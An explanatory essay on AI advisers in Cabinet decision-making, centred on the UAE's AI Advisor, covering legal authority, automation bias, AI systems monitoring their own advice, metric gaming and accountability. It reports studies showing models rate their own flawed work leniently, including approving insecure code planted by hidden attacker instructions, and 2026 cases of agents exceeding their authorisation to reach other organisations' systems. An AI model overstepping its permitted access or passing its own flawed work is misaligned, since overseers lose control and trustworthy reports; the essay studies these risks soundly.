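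Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change with technology, because governments increasingly make complex decisions without any human mental process. He also worried that citizens could receive an official letter, act on it and then learn that it had no legal force. That worry seems justified, since the majority's approach allowed the tax office to benefit from its own careless letter.

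*Pintarich* does not settle the case of an AI adviser either, because the tax officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. A minister who signs an AI recommendation has reached a conclusion, even if it is only "do what the system suggests". The majority did not have to consider how much thought the mental process requires when a person knowingly adopts a machine's answer.

Legislatures can avoid the problem by statute. Australia's Migration Act has for years allowed the immigration minister to arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats those decisions as the minister's own. *Adoption of AI in the public sector*, Australian Government guidance for agencies, advises that the law must authorise the use of AI, particularly where the outcome depends on discretion. Under the guidance, the existing decision makers are responsible and should understand both what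 goes into the system and what comes out.

Newer rules give more weight to effective control over a decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score, formally only advice to a lender, can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". These rules protect individuals whose personal data an organisation processes, so they would not normally cover a Cabinet decision about buses, which can affect thousands of people without anyone processing their personal data. English, Australian and EU rulings also do not bind an Emirati court.

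### What the UAE's system for issuing decisions might do

On the day the UAE Cabinet launched its AI Advisor, it also approved the separate system for issuing Cabinet decisions. The published descriptions are one sentence long in each language, and they fit several arrangements that would give the adviser very different amounts of control.

| Possible arrangement | Whose judgement would fix the outcome | Fit with the published wording |
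|---|---|---|
| After a meeting, AI writes up the decision, checks it against existing law and sends it to ministries | Ministers, apart from choices of wording | Fits "issue" well, but explains faster decision-making poorly |
| AI circulates proposals between meetings, and every minister must reply | Ministers on the items they study, the adviser on the rest | Fits both continuity and speed |
| AI circulates proposals between meetings, and silence counts as consent | The adviser, on any item nobody opens | Fits equally well |
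| One person approves routine decisions on the Cabinet's behalf | That person, or the adviser if the person does not check | Possible, but neither version names an approver |
| AI issues routine decisions under rules the Cabinet has set | Whoever wrote the rules, and the adviser wherever the rules leave room | Not excluded, but neither version claims it |

In Al Bayan's Arabic report, *محمد بن راشد يوجه 3 رسائل رئيسية لفرق العمل* (2026), the system is for issuing "its decisions", meaning the Cabinet's own and not those of individual ministries. The Arabic grammar indicates that AI supports the governance framework, whereas WAM's English could mean that it supports either the framework or the system. This slightly favours reading the system as a procedure with AI-assisted controls rather than software that issues decisions. But the inference depends on one letter at the end of a word, which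 a newspaper could easily have dropped.

The stated purpose is more informative. Arabic has different words for issuing a decision and taking one, and Al Bayan's sentence uses both. It says the Cabinet approved a system for issuing decisions so that it could take them quickly. Software that only formats and distributes finished texts would help the Cabinet issue decisions faster but do little to help it take them. The stated purpose is therefore evidence against the narrowest arrangement in the table, though officials often promise more when they announce a tool than it delivers.

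General statements by Emirati leaders and experts differ on AI's role in decision-making. In April the prime minister said the government would use agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", but he was describing government operations as a whole, not how the Cabinet makes its own decisions. In September Emirati experts told the state news agency that the AI Advisor would support ministers without replacing the human role in decision-making, but these experts do not set Cabinet procedure.

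The wording establishes that the Cabinet has an approved arrangement for issuing its decisions, that the AI Advisor is part of it, and that the government wants it to be quick. It does not show that AI now makes Cabinet decisions, or that ministers read each one before it is issued. "A governed framework" could mean strict rules on approval or only a log of who used the software. Even if a published rule required a minister to approve every decision, the second and third arrangements in the table would be hard to tell apart unless the rule specified whether approval requires a reply.

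### Whether human sign-off catches mistakes

Governments usually answer these worries with human sign-off, a rule that a person must approve an AI output before it takes effect. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, others stressed that officials could override the software, and others required meaningful human involvement. Green found that the policies assumed people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, which the research did not support. He argued that they could therefore do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person overseeing it.

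Green wrote before officials had access to language models, and more recent experiments mostly support him. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as one programmed to be fair. Although the task was close to their own jobs, their oversight did not prevent the discrimination, partly because many of them already had similar biases.

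Knowing how AI fails may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers had put mistakes into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors with sound advice. The sample was small and the cases were on paper, but the doctors were working in their own field, whereas a minister voting on a colleague's proposal often is not.

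There is still a good case for requiring a signature, because it gives someone the power to stop a decision. Even if people rarely use that power, it can affect how others behave. Transport officials who expect a sceptical finance minister to read the paper will work out the cost of the depots before she asks. A count of mistakes caught at the final stage wouldn't include this benefit, because the officials would have avoided the mistakes earlier.

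People also check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer of the errors that come from relying on automation. A minister in a parliamentary system expects to answer for her choices more publicly than most people do, though this helps less if she expects the software to be blamed.

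A minister's sign-off is also probably better at catching some mistakes than others. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI to begin with, and to worsen them where the AI was better. An experienced minister may well be better than software at judging whether a town will put up with roadworks, or whether a coalition partner will accept the cost, but she is unlikely to be better at finding a wrong growth rate on page 40 of a forecast. Her sign-off is a reasonable safeguard against political misjudgements, but it is probably the wrong stage for a government to rely on to catch errors in the figures.

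The design of the approval step matters too. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by requiring their own answer before showing its recommendation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced this reliance. Ministers who choose their own system might therefore pick one that makes them less likely to check its advice.

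Green proposed that governments stop assuming oversight works and require each agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify the use, show evidence that people can oversee it as the policy intends, and submit both for public review. For a Cabinet, the equivalent would be a trial with realistic papers before the system goes live. This would go further than the product testing in the UK Government playbook because it would also test the people who approve the output. Ministers might be less willing than the software's developers to take part.

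### Three minutes for each item

Even capable and motivated ministers need time. If a Cabinet meets for two hours with 40 items on its agenda, it has an average of three minutes for each. If AI helps ministries prepare papers twice as fast and the agenda grows to 80 items, each gets 90 seconds. The UAE is aiming for gains of roughly this size. The strategy described in WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) is meant to cut the time needed to develop strategies and carry out government operations by at least half. Cabinet agendas may not double as a result, but faster drafting does not in itself give ministers more meeting time.

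The average time per item also overstates how long routine items get, because Cabinets spend most of their time on disputes. If four contested items take fifteen minutes each in a two-hour meeting, an hour is left for everything else. With 40 items on the agenda, the other 36 get 100 seconds each. With 80, the other 76 get about 47 seconds each, roughly enough to read out the title and the recommendation.

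Many ministers do their thinking before the meeting, but they have little time for it then either. At twenty minutes a paper, 40 papers take more than 13 hours to read and 80 take almost 27. Australian ministers receive final papers three working days before the meeting, and they also have departments to run. Committees and private offices reduce the load. AI summaries would too, which is why ministers would come to depend on them.

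An Australian court has treated reading time as evidence of whether a minister really decided. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration* (2017), the Full Federal Court set aside two visa cancellations because the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on both cases together, and the judges inferred that he could not have properly considered the material in that time. The ruling would not apply directly to Cabinet, because the law required the minister to consider those cases personally and courts seldom look inside Cabinet meetings. But a Cabinet with an 80-item agenda would have even less time for each decision.

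A low rejection rate proves little about the quality of AI advice, though a government might cite it as a sign that the advice is good. Two invented Cabinets illustrate the problem. Each considers 1,000 AI recommendations a year, in 25 meetings of 40 items. For simplicity, the example assumes that ministers catch every bad recommendation they examine and never reject a good one.

| | Careful Cabinet | Hurried Cabinet |
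|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Share of recommendations that ministers examine | All | One in ten |
| Recommendations rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Rate of departure from AI advice | 2% | 2% |
| Bad recommendations accepted | 0 | 180 |

Ministers in both governments overruled the adviser 2% of the time, but the first government has an excellent adviser and attentive ministers, while the second has accepted 180 bad recommendations. A higher rate would be ambiguous too, since ministers might be rejecting good advice out of habit or to please a lobby.

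The quickest way to tell the two Cabinets apart would be for an independent team to review 30 randomly chosen recommendations that ministers accepted, with days for each paper instead of minutes. The team would find nothing wrong in the careful Cabinet but should find five or six bad recommendations in the hurried one, where the chance of finding none is less than one in 400. Real cases would be less clear, because reviewers disagree about what counts as a bad recommendation, especially when the dispute is about values. The team could start with mistakes that are easier to agree on, such as missing costs, misread laws and figures that do not match their source.

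Comparing meetings with short and long agendas is a simpler way to look for signs that ministers are approving advice without weighing it. If they reject 5% of recommendations in short meetings and 1% in long ones, they are most likely running out of time, since the adviser has no obvious reason to improve on busy days. Long agendas may contain easier items, so the comparison should be between similar kinds of decision. A government could also check how often its Cabinet departed from officials' recommendations before it had an AI adviser. If it did so just as rarely then, ministers may already have been approving advice with little scrutiny.

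Records of who opened which paper, and for how long, would help to identify items nobody read, but a minister can leave a document open without reading it. A better check would be to ask each minister the next day for the main objection to two or three randomly chosen items. A minister who had weighed the bus scheme should be able to mention the depots.

If the results were poor, the Cabinet could ask ministers to sign fewer items. It might choose ten of the 40 for real discussion, at twelve minutes each, and openly delegate the other 30 to named ministers or officials with the time to study them. Ministers would have less formal authority than they have now but more control over the decisions they kept.

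## Can a system that advised on a decision also monitor it?

Once ministers have approved the electric buses, someone has to check whether the scheme is working. The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor is meant to help with this as well as give advice, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). Even though software has no career to protect, combining the two jobs creates a conflict because the same assumptions can shape both the advice and the test of it.

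Suppose the adviser forecast that the buses would carry 10,000 passengers a month by the end of their first year. That forecast becomes the standard of success, so 10,500 passengers looks good even if a rail link would have carried 20,000. The adviser also picks the indicators. It recommended the buses based on expected ridership, so it counts tickets sold and not the residents who missed hospital appointments for lack of an evening service. If sales reach only 9,000, the same system decides whether to attribute the shortfall to the scheme or to a wet winter. Its report then becomes evidence for the next recommendation, so rating the first towns "broadly on track" supports buying buses for twenty more.

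An early mistake can go undetected through all of this. If the adviser overlooked that most residents travel after six o'clock, it would leave that fact out of its forecast, indicators and report.

Accountants have had a similar argument about auditors who also work as consultants. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved misleading accounts. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling the companies they audit certain services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems. An auditor who finds fault might lose the consulting contract, and one who designed the system for recording debts would be checking their own work, probably using the assumptions they had built into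 it.

The worry about fees applies to an AI adviser's supplier, which is more likely to keep its contract if the system's reports show that its advice worked. The worry about checking one's own work applies to the software itself, even if nobody is dishonest. But auditing is an imperfect precedent, because Congress acted on an obvious conflict of interest before anyone had firmly established how much harm it did. Defenders of consulting argued that it taught auditors how a client's business worked, and DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between an auditor's consulting fees and its willingness to warn that a client might fail.

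### Whether models favour their own work

Self-preference is an AI model's tendency to rate its own output more favourably than equally good output from elsewhere. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), which used summaries of news articles, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that self-preference rose with a model's ability to recognise its own text. But a good model may prefer its own work because the work is better.

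*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested that objection using maths, factual and coding questions with verifiable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate model, was correct about 97% of the times it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, which is the kind of case a monitor needs to catch, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

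Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, then showed that most of this apparent bias has little to do with authorship. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with a wrong one from another model. If the judge was just as likely to prefer the other model's mistake, it was not favouring itself. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction. When they repeated the 2024 experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than another model's. Some larger models still had a clear preference for their own answers. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers about 19 percentage points more than other models' wrong answers.

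This should reassure anyone who worries that an AI adviser would defend its reputation, but the adviser may still monitor a decision poorly, because a model that gets a question wrong is often bad at recognising wrong answers to that question, whoever wrote them. An adviser that misunderstood how people in the regional towns travel would probably misread the passenger data for the same reason, even if it had no bias towards its own recommendation.

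Precise criteria reduce a model's bias toward its own work but do not remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models as judges of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a text avoided commas. When a text failed a criterion, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if the judge had written it. The effect varied widely, and on the test of simple instructions it was statistically clear for only two of the 12 models. On a coding test, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures at about 20 times the rate for unrelated models' failures, but such errors were few because it judged 97% of all the criteria correctly.

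Pombal and colleagues also used medical conversations, where the criteria call for more judgement. GPT-5's scores favoured itself by about 4 points out of 100, and models favoured themselves more on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. By analogy, a government could more readily trust an AI adviser to report whether a nursery it recommended has opened than whether the staff there treat children well.

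### When a model remembers its earlier choice

A system that monitors a decision it advised on has a record of its own recommendation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this by having 10 models rate computer code and other actions in two settings. Each model rated an action in the conversation where it had just produced it, and rated the same action in a new conversation where it was presented as a user's submission.

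Models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own earlier work. When GPT-5 rated code it had written, it gave a working piece of code a higher rating than a broken one 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% when it rated the code one turn after writing it, and 89% when it rated the code in the same reply. The drop came mostly from generous ratings for broken code. In another test, a model was five times more likely to approve code containing a security flaw that an attacker's hidden instructions had led it to write.

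Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and giving it more time to reason did not reliably help. The bias depended on whether the code appeared as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation, so starting a new conversation largely avoided it. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias often disappeared when a model rated another model's code. A government that tested its monitor only on old files written by officials could therefore fail to notice that it was too lenient towards the adviser's own recommendations. The experiments used short, simple tasks, and nobody knows how the effect would develop over the three or four years of a real programme.

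Older and smaller models are also more likely to keep their first answer when they can see it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave them advice, and let them choose again. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when the researchers hid it. Yet the model gave opposing advice at least twice the weight that the adviser's stated accuracy justified. An AI monitor with both tendencies might defend its forecast for months and then give way too easily when the transport ministry complained about a poor rating.

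The best counter-evidence comes from *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), which adapted a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw. Staw found that people tended to put more money into a failing investment if they had made it themselves. OpenAI's o4-mini put in slightly less. Given another $20 million to divide between two parts of a company, it gave the failing part an average of $4.65 million if it had chosen that part itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. On this test, it would make a better monitor than Staw's human investors.

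That result did not hold in every setting. Barkett and colleagues report that 99.2% of trials ended in escalation when two AI agents deliberated as equals, compared with 46.2% when one agent decided and the other only advised. When the researchers told the model to play an executive who had championed the failing division for two decades and whose finances depended on it, it gave that division 69% of the money on average. These figures come from one model, and the instructions for the executive were extreme. Still, a government with 32 AI advisers should test whether they persuade one another to persist with failing programmes, and it should avoid asking any of them to champion a programme.

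### Whether a second model would be independent

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, suggest that having one company's model advise and another's monitor would help less than a government might expect. They asked models to pick the better of two answers and checked how often they made the same mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of one set of 400 pairs. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

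If an adviser and a monitor each make mistakes on 8% of questions and their errors are independent, the monitor will repeat only 8% of the adviser's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, it will repeat about 60% of them. Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to, using the formula n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Together, the three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten judges, made by running five smaller models with two sets of instructions each, is equivalent to about 3.5.

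Researchers disagree about how much the supplier matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, whereas Hossain and colleagues found about as much overlap between companies as among Google's Gemini models. Both studies, along with *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), found more overlap among accurate models. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the most independent combination mixed leading models with small, weaker ones, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A government might therefore have to give up some accuracy to get a more independent monitor. None of these tests involved policy outcomes, where models' errors could overlap more or less.

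Hiding who wrote the advice also only partly works. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models judge pairs of answers to questions about long texts. Replacing two words in a model's own answer with synonyms made the model less likely to favour that answer when it was wrong. But the self-preference came back when they had the model rewrite the competing answer in its own style, because with both answers in the same style, the model chose the one it agreed with.

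Removing the AI adviser's name from a bus forecast would therefore do little if the monitor shared the adviser's assumptions about buses. It would probably help more to withhold the forecast and the recommendation until the monitor had assessed the data. Different data would help too. A survey of residents who never take the bus could reveal something that ticket sales would not.

### What shared assumptions cost across 100 decisions

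The harm from a lenient monitor is easier to see across a whole programme of government. In an example with assumed numbers, a Cabinet has taken 100 decisions, 30 of which are failing. An independent monitor catches 24 of the failures, while one that shares the adviser's assumptions catches 15. Both wrongly flag 7 of the 70 sound decisions.

| | Independent monitor | Monitor that shares the adviser's assumptions |
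|---|---|---|
| Failing decisions caught | 24 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Sound decisions wrongly flagged | 7 of 70 | 7 of 70 |
| Decisions reported as "on track" | 69 | 78 |
| "On track" reports that are wrong | 6 (about 9%) | 15 (about 19%) |

The worse monitor would make the government look more successful, because it marks 78 decisions as on track instead of 69. Ministers would struggle to notice the difference, because officials normally investigate warnings, and both monitors raise seven false alarms. Someone would have to check decisions marked as on track to find the other nine failures.

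The gap also affects later advice. An adviser that learns from the second monitor's reports would treat 78% of its past recommendations as successes, when only 70% had succeeded. If the developers used those reports to train the next version, they would reward some failures as successes.

The seriousness of this problem depends on how many failures the shared assumptions hide. If they make the monitor miss two more failures instead of nine, 8 of its 71 "on track" reports (about 11%) would be wrong, and a government might reasonably accept that in return for a cheaper and faster system. The studies of self-preference don't establish whether two or nine is closer to the truth for Cabinet decisions.

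### Counting places is easier than judging care

An independent monitor can also be wrong if it measures the wrong thing, or if the people it monitors learn to satisfy its measures. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, examines this problem in the English health service. From 2001 the government gave hospitals and ambulance services star ratings that depended heavily on a few targets, and managers of the worst-rated organisations could lose their jobs. Reported waiting times fell sharply.

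Some of the improvement came from gaming. Ambulance crews were supposed to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some services altered their records to make late arrivals appear just within the limit. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four-hour limit on emergency department waits started only when patients came in. One eye hospital met its target for new patients by postponing follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody had checked the figures systematically.

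An AI tracker for Abu Dhabi's nursery expansion, which is meant to reach 12,000 places by 2029, would face the same difficulty. The tracker is hypothetical, although the emirate's AI platform is designed to simplify follow-up on decisions. The council's account of the nurseries, as reported by Gulf News, shows which facts are easy to collect. It gives exact figures for enrolment and working mothers, but only general statements that the nurseries have strengthened children's Arabic and helped to identify developmental needs early.

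Suppose that good care requires one carer for every six children. Nine thousand extra children would need 1,500 more carers. If the nurseries could recruit only 1,000, managers could still open every place by giving each carer nine children, and a tracker that counted places would report complete success. Other measures have weaknesses too:

| Measure | How managers could improve it without improving care |
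|---|---|
| Places opened | Enlarge the groups in existing rooms |
| Share of places filled | Build where demand is highest and leave remote families waiting |
| Children per carer | Count office staff and trainees as carers |
| Parents' satisfaction | Survey families soon after a child starts, before problems appear |
| Developmental checks completed | Rush the checks and record few concerns |

At the same meeting, the council approved a reproductive health programme that aims to raise the success rate of IVF, a fertility treatment, to 80% by 2030. A clinic could raise its success rate by improving treatment or by turning away the patients least likely to conceive. There is no evidence that clinics in Abu Dhabi turn such patients away, but a monitor that tracks only the success rate could not distinguish this from better treatment.

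The council seems aware of the general problem. The first phase of its Liveability Strategy, a programme of neighbourhood improvements, completed more than 60 major projects and raised an index of district completion from 67% to 84%. Gulf News reports that the second phase shifts the focus from providing facilities to improving how well they operate. This is the right focus, but how well facilities operate is much harder to measure than whether they have been provided.

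AI could make gaming easier or harder. A tracker that rates every nursery by one fixed formula lets managers work out exactly what earns a good rating, especially if they can see their rating change each day. But software could compare reported staff numbers with the payroll, read thousands of inspectors' notes, or flag a suspicious number of results just inside a limit, as with the ambulances. Bevan and Hood recommended less predictable measurement and more scrutiny in person. A government could follow that advice by sending inspectors who have not seen the tracker's ratings on unannounced visits to randomly chosen nurseries.

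### From reading data to changing budgets

The UAE has not explained what its system's "follow-up" involves. The risks depend on whether a monitoring system only reads data and reports to ministers, or also contacts ministries or changes budgets and instructions.

If a system that only reads data makes a mistake, it produces a misleading report. In the example of 100 decisions, each of the seven false alarms would lead to a conversation in which an official could explain that the programme was fine. This would waste time but would not stop the programme.

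Contacting ministries is riskier, because a message from the Cabinet's system carries the Cabinet's authority. If the tracker's weekly messages cover the number of nursery places opened but never staff turnover, officials will soon focus on places, even though no minister ordered that change in priorities. The system could also misread the minute and pursue a ministry over something the Cabinet never requested, and a junior official might comply rather than question it.

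If a monitoring system can change budgets, its errors directly affect policy. Given the power to freeze money for failing programmes, the monitor would freeze funding for seven sound ones. If it shared the adviser's assumptions, it would also keep funding 15 failures. Budget changes would also make the original advice harder to test. If the monitor moved money from staff training to construction because construction was behind schedule, a later evaluator would find it hard to tell whether the original plan was bad or the change had undermined it.

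A monitor with permission to act could also exceed its authority, even if its policy judgement is sound. In 2026 AI companies reported several cases in which their agents did more than they were authorised to do, and in some of them the agents reached other organisations' computer systems. These incidents mostly happened during testing or training, and a Cabinet system might not behave the same way, but they show that telling an agent to stay within certain limits is not always enough. A government that tells its monitor not to change budgets should also give it an account that cannot change them, on a system the monitor does not control.

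Some actions may still be worth allowing. Sending a standard reminder two days before an agreed deadline saves officials work, and a mistaken reminder does little harm. Limiting how many messages the system can send, and having a named official see them all, would deal with most of the risk. Moving money should require a separate decision by someone with the authority to make it, even if that takes a week.

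### Officials who are always being watched

A delivery unit that reviews progress every quarter leaves officials alone for most of the year. An AI monitor could check their work every day, but more frequent checks produce more false alarms. In the example, each check wrongly flags 10% of sound decisions. If the monitor ran the same check every month and its errors were independent from month to month, it would flag about 50 of the 70 sound decisions at least once in a year. In practice, it would tend to flag the same sound decisions repeatedly, so the number would be lower, but officials could still spend much of their time explaining programmes that had nothing wrong with them.

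Research on other workplaces gives little reason to expect monitoring to improve officials' work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 94 groups of workers. It found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, and found that it increased stress. Workers viewed monitoring more favourably when employers were open about it and made it less intrusive. Most of these workers were not senior officials, whose output is harder to count, so the results may not apply exactly to Cabinet work.

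Continuous monitoring could also damage the information it depends on. An official who worries about recruitment for a nursery programme might now write a frank email to a colleague in the finance ministry. If she knows that software reads her email and may lower the programme's rating, she could phone instead, or wait until she is certain. The written record would then understate officials' doubts, and a system bought to give ministers earlier warnings would delay them.

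Automatic data collection could also spare officials some of the forms that central departments ask them to fill in, and a dated record of an early warning could protect an official whom a minister later blamed. How officials fare depends largely on whether the system monitors programmes or people. Monitoring the programme requires data on how many carers the nurseries have hired, but not on which official took three days to answer a message. A government could write that distinction into the system's access rights, tell officials what data the system reads, and give them a day or two to correct a rating before ministers receive it.

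### Keeping the memory while separating the roles

Completely separating the adviser from the monitor would deprive the monitor of the reasons for the recommendation, including assumptions that may not be in the minute. For example, the nursery plan might work only if the emirate can recruit 400 carers in its first year. A monitor with this information can warn ministers when recruitment reaches only 250, long before the plan misses a target for places. An evaluator who arrives in 2029 could report that the plan had failed, but too late for ministers to act on the warning.

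Continuity also protects the original aims. If a scheme to help children learn turns into a construction project, a system with the first Cabinet paper on file can remind ministers what they wanted without needing to judge whether they have achieved it.

A government could let the AI adviser monitor whether its own assumptions hold and have someone else judge whether the policy succeeds. The adviser would list its assumptions before the Cabinet decided, then report any departures from them. Others can check a report that "recruitment is 150 below the assumed level", and it leaves much less room for leniency than "the programme is broadly on track". Other safeguards would address the remaining risks, though none is complete.

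| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The Cabinet fixes the measures of success before it decides | The adviser sets an easy standard or changes it later | Ministries game the measures they know about |
| A separate evaluator reaches a view before seeing the adviser's | The adviser's assumptions carry over into the verdict | The evaluator relies on the same data or a similar model |
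| The monitor has read-only access | A mistaken alarm changes a budget or an instruction | A wrong report still misleads ministers |

For the nurseries, the council could agree in advance on a target for places filled by the end of 2027, a maximum number of children per carer, and inspection results at least as good as those of the ten existing nurseries. The adviser could propose these measures, but a statistics office or an inspectorate should be able to change them before ministers approve them. Circumstances will change over three years, so the council must be free to revise a measure that no longer makes sense. Reports could then still show the old measure beside the new one, so that nobody can hide a failure by changing the measure.

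The separate evaluator does not have to be a person, but the research on shared errors is a good reason to involve people, at least for large programmes. Human evaluators can visit a nursery and ask a carer why her colleagues are leaving. They are not automatically independent either, since a team that reports to the minister who sponsored the expansion has more reason to be lenient than most software does. For smaller decisions, where a full evaluation would cost too much, a different model with a new conversation and its own data would be better than the adviser alone.

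A government could test these arrangements before relying on them. It could take 100 completed programmes with known results, confidential enough that they would not be in the models' training data. The adviser would read the original papers and make recommendations. Researchers would then release the progress data month by month to four monitors: the adviser itself, the same model in a new conversation, another company's model and a human team. They would count how many failures each monitor caught, how early it caught them, and how many sound programmes it wrongly flagged.

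Such a test need not be much larger than the worked example. If 30 of the programmes failed, the adviser might catch 15 of the failures, and the human team might catch those 15 plus nine more. If the two were equally good monitors, a gap that one-sided would arise by chance less than once in 250 trials. If the adviser caught nearly as many failures as the human team, the government could let it monitor routine decisions and keep its human evaluators for the expensive ones.

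## Who answers when an AI-assisted decision fails?

Imagine that the electric bus scheme has failed. The Cabinet approved 200 buses, and two years later 120 of them stand in a field because nobody budgeted for depots to charge them in. An inquiry finds that a transport official copied the cost estimate from a city scheme that already had depots. The AI adviser compared the estimate with earlier Cabinet papers and called it "in line with similar projects". It would have detected the missing depot costs a month earlier, before the office that runs it installed an update. The supplier's engineers knew the update was worse at reading cost tables and had mentioned this on page 14 of their technical notes. The transport minister signed the paper, and her colleagues approved it in two minutes. The regional agency that received the buses saw the problem within weeks and told the ministry, but its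 progress reports covered only the number of buses delivered, as the Cabinet had asked.

| Contributor | What they knew | What they could have done | Who can make them explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport minister | The summary and the recommendation | Asked where the buses would charge | Parliament and the prime minister |
| The rest of the Cabinet | The same summary | Sent the paper back | Parliament, though the discussion stays secret |
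| Transport ministry | Where the estimate came from, and later that there were no depots | Checked the estimate against the towns, or warned the minister | The minister, and a parliamentary committee through senior officials |
| Office that runs the adviser | That it had installed an update | Tested the update on old papers first | The prime minister, and perhaps a committee |
| Supplier | That the update read cost tables badly | Telephoned the office | The government, as far as the contract allows |
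| Regional agency | That there were no depots | Reported it to the Cabinet as well as the ministry | The ministry and public auditors |

The minister is the most accountable person in the table, but she was among the least informed. The engineers, who understood the fault best, answer to the government only through a contract.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions, in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson was dissatisfied with two common solutions. If the person at the top answers for everything, "taking responsibility" becomes a ritual that has few consequences for that person and doesn't explain what went wrong.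 If the whole group answers, an official who objected is blamed as much as one who kept quiet. He preferred to judge people individually, asking whether what each did or failed to do contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it.

An AI adviser makes ignorance a more plausible excuse for almost everybody. The transport official can claim that the adviser would normally have caught the mistake. The minister can claim that the adviser had checked the costs, and the other ministers can claim that both she and the adviser were satisfied. Each relied on a check that someone else was supposed to make. Thompson's test still distinguishes between them, because ignorance is a weaker excuse for people whose job was to find out. The office that ran the adviser was responsible for knowing what the update had changed.

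In 2019 Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described a different danger, that a person with little control over an automated system may take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, although a control-room light had shown only that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it was stuck open.

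In the bus case, the person most likely to be blamed is a junior finance official who approves the adviser's cost checks. She gets 60 a day, which leaves eight minutes for each, and her name is on every approval. Dismissing her would satisfy a demand for someone to blame but leave the update in place.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that a person is properly responsible only if they have both room to decide and something to lose. By this test, a person in a moral crumple zone has something to lose but no room to decide. An AI system has nothing to lose, and no penalty reliably deters it. They compare AI to the procedures, files and hierarchies that bureaucracies already rely on. An official may cite a rule or an AI output to justify a decision, but neither becomes responsible for it. Treating the software as a culprit creates what they call an "ethics sink", where responsibility disappears because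 people have assigned it to something that cannot bear it. Giving Albania's Diella a ministerial title encourages people to make this mistake.

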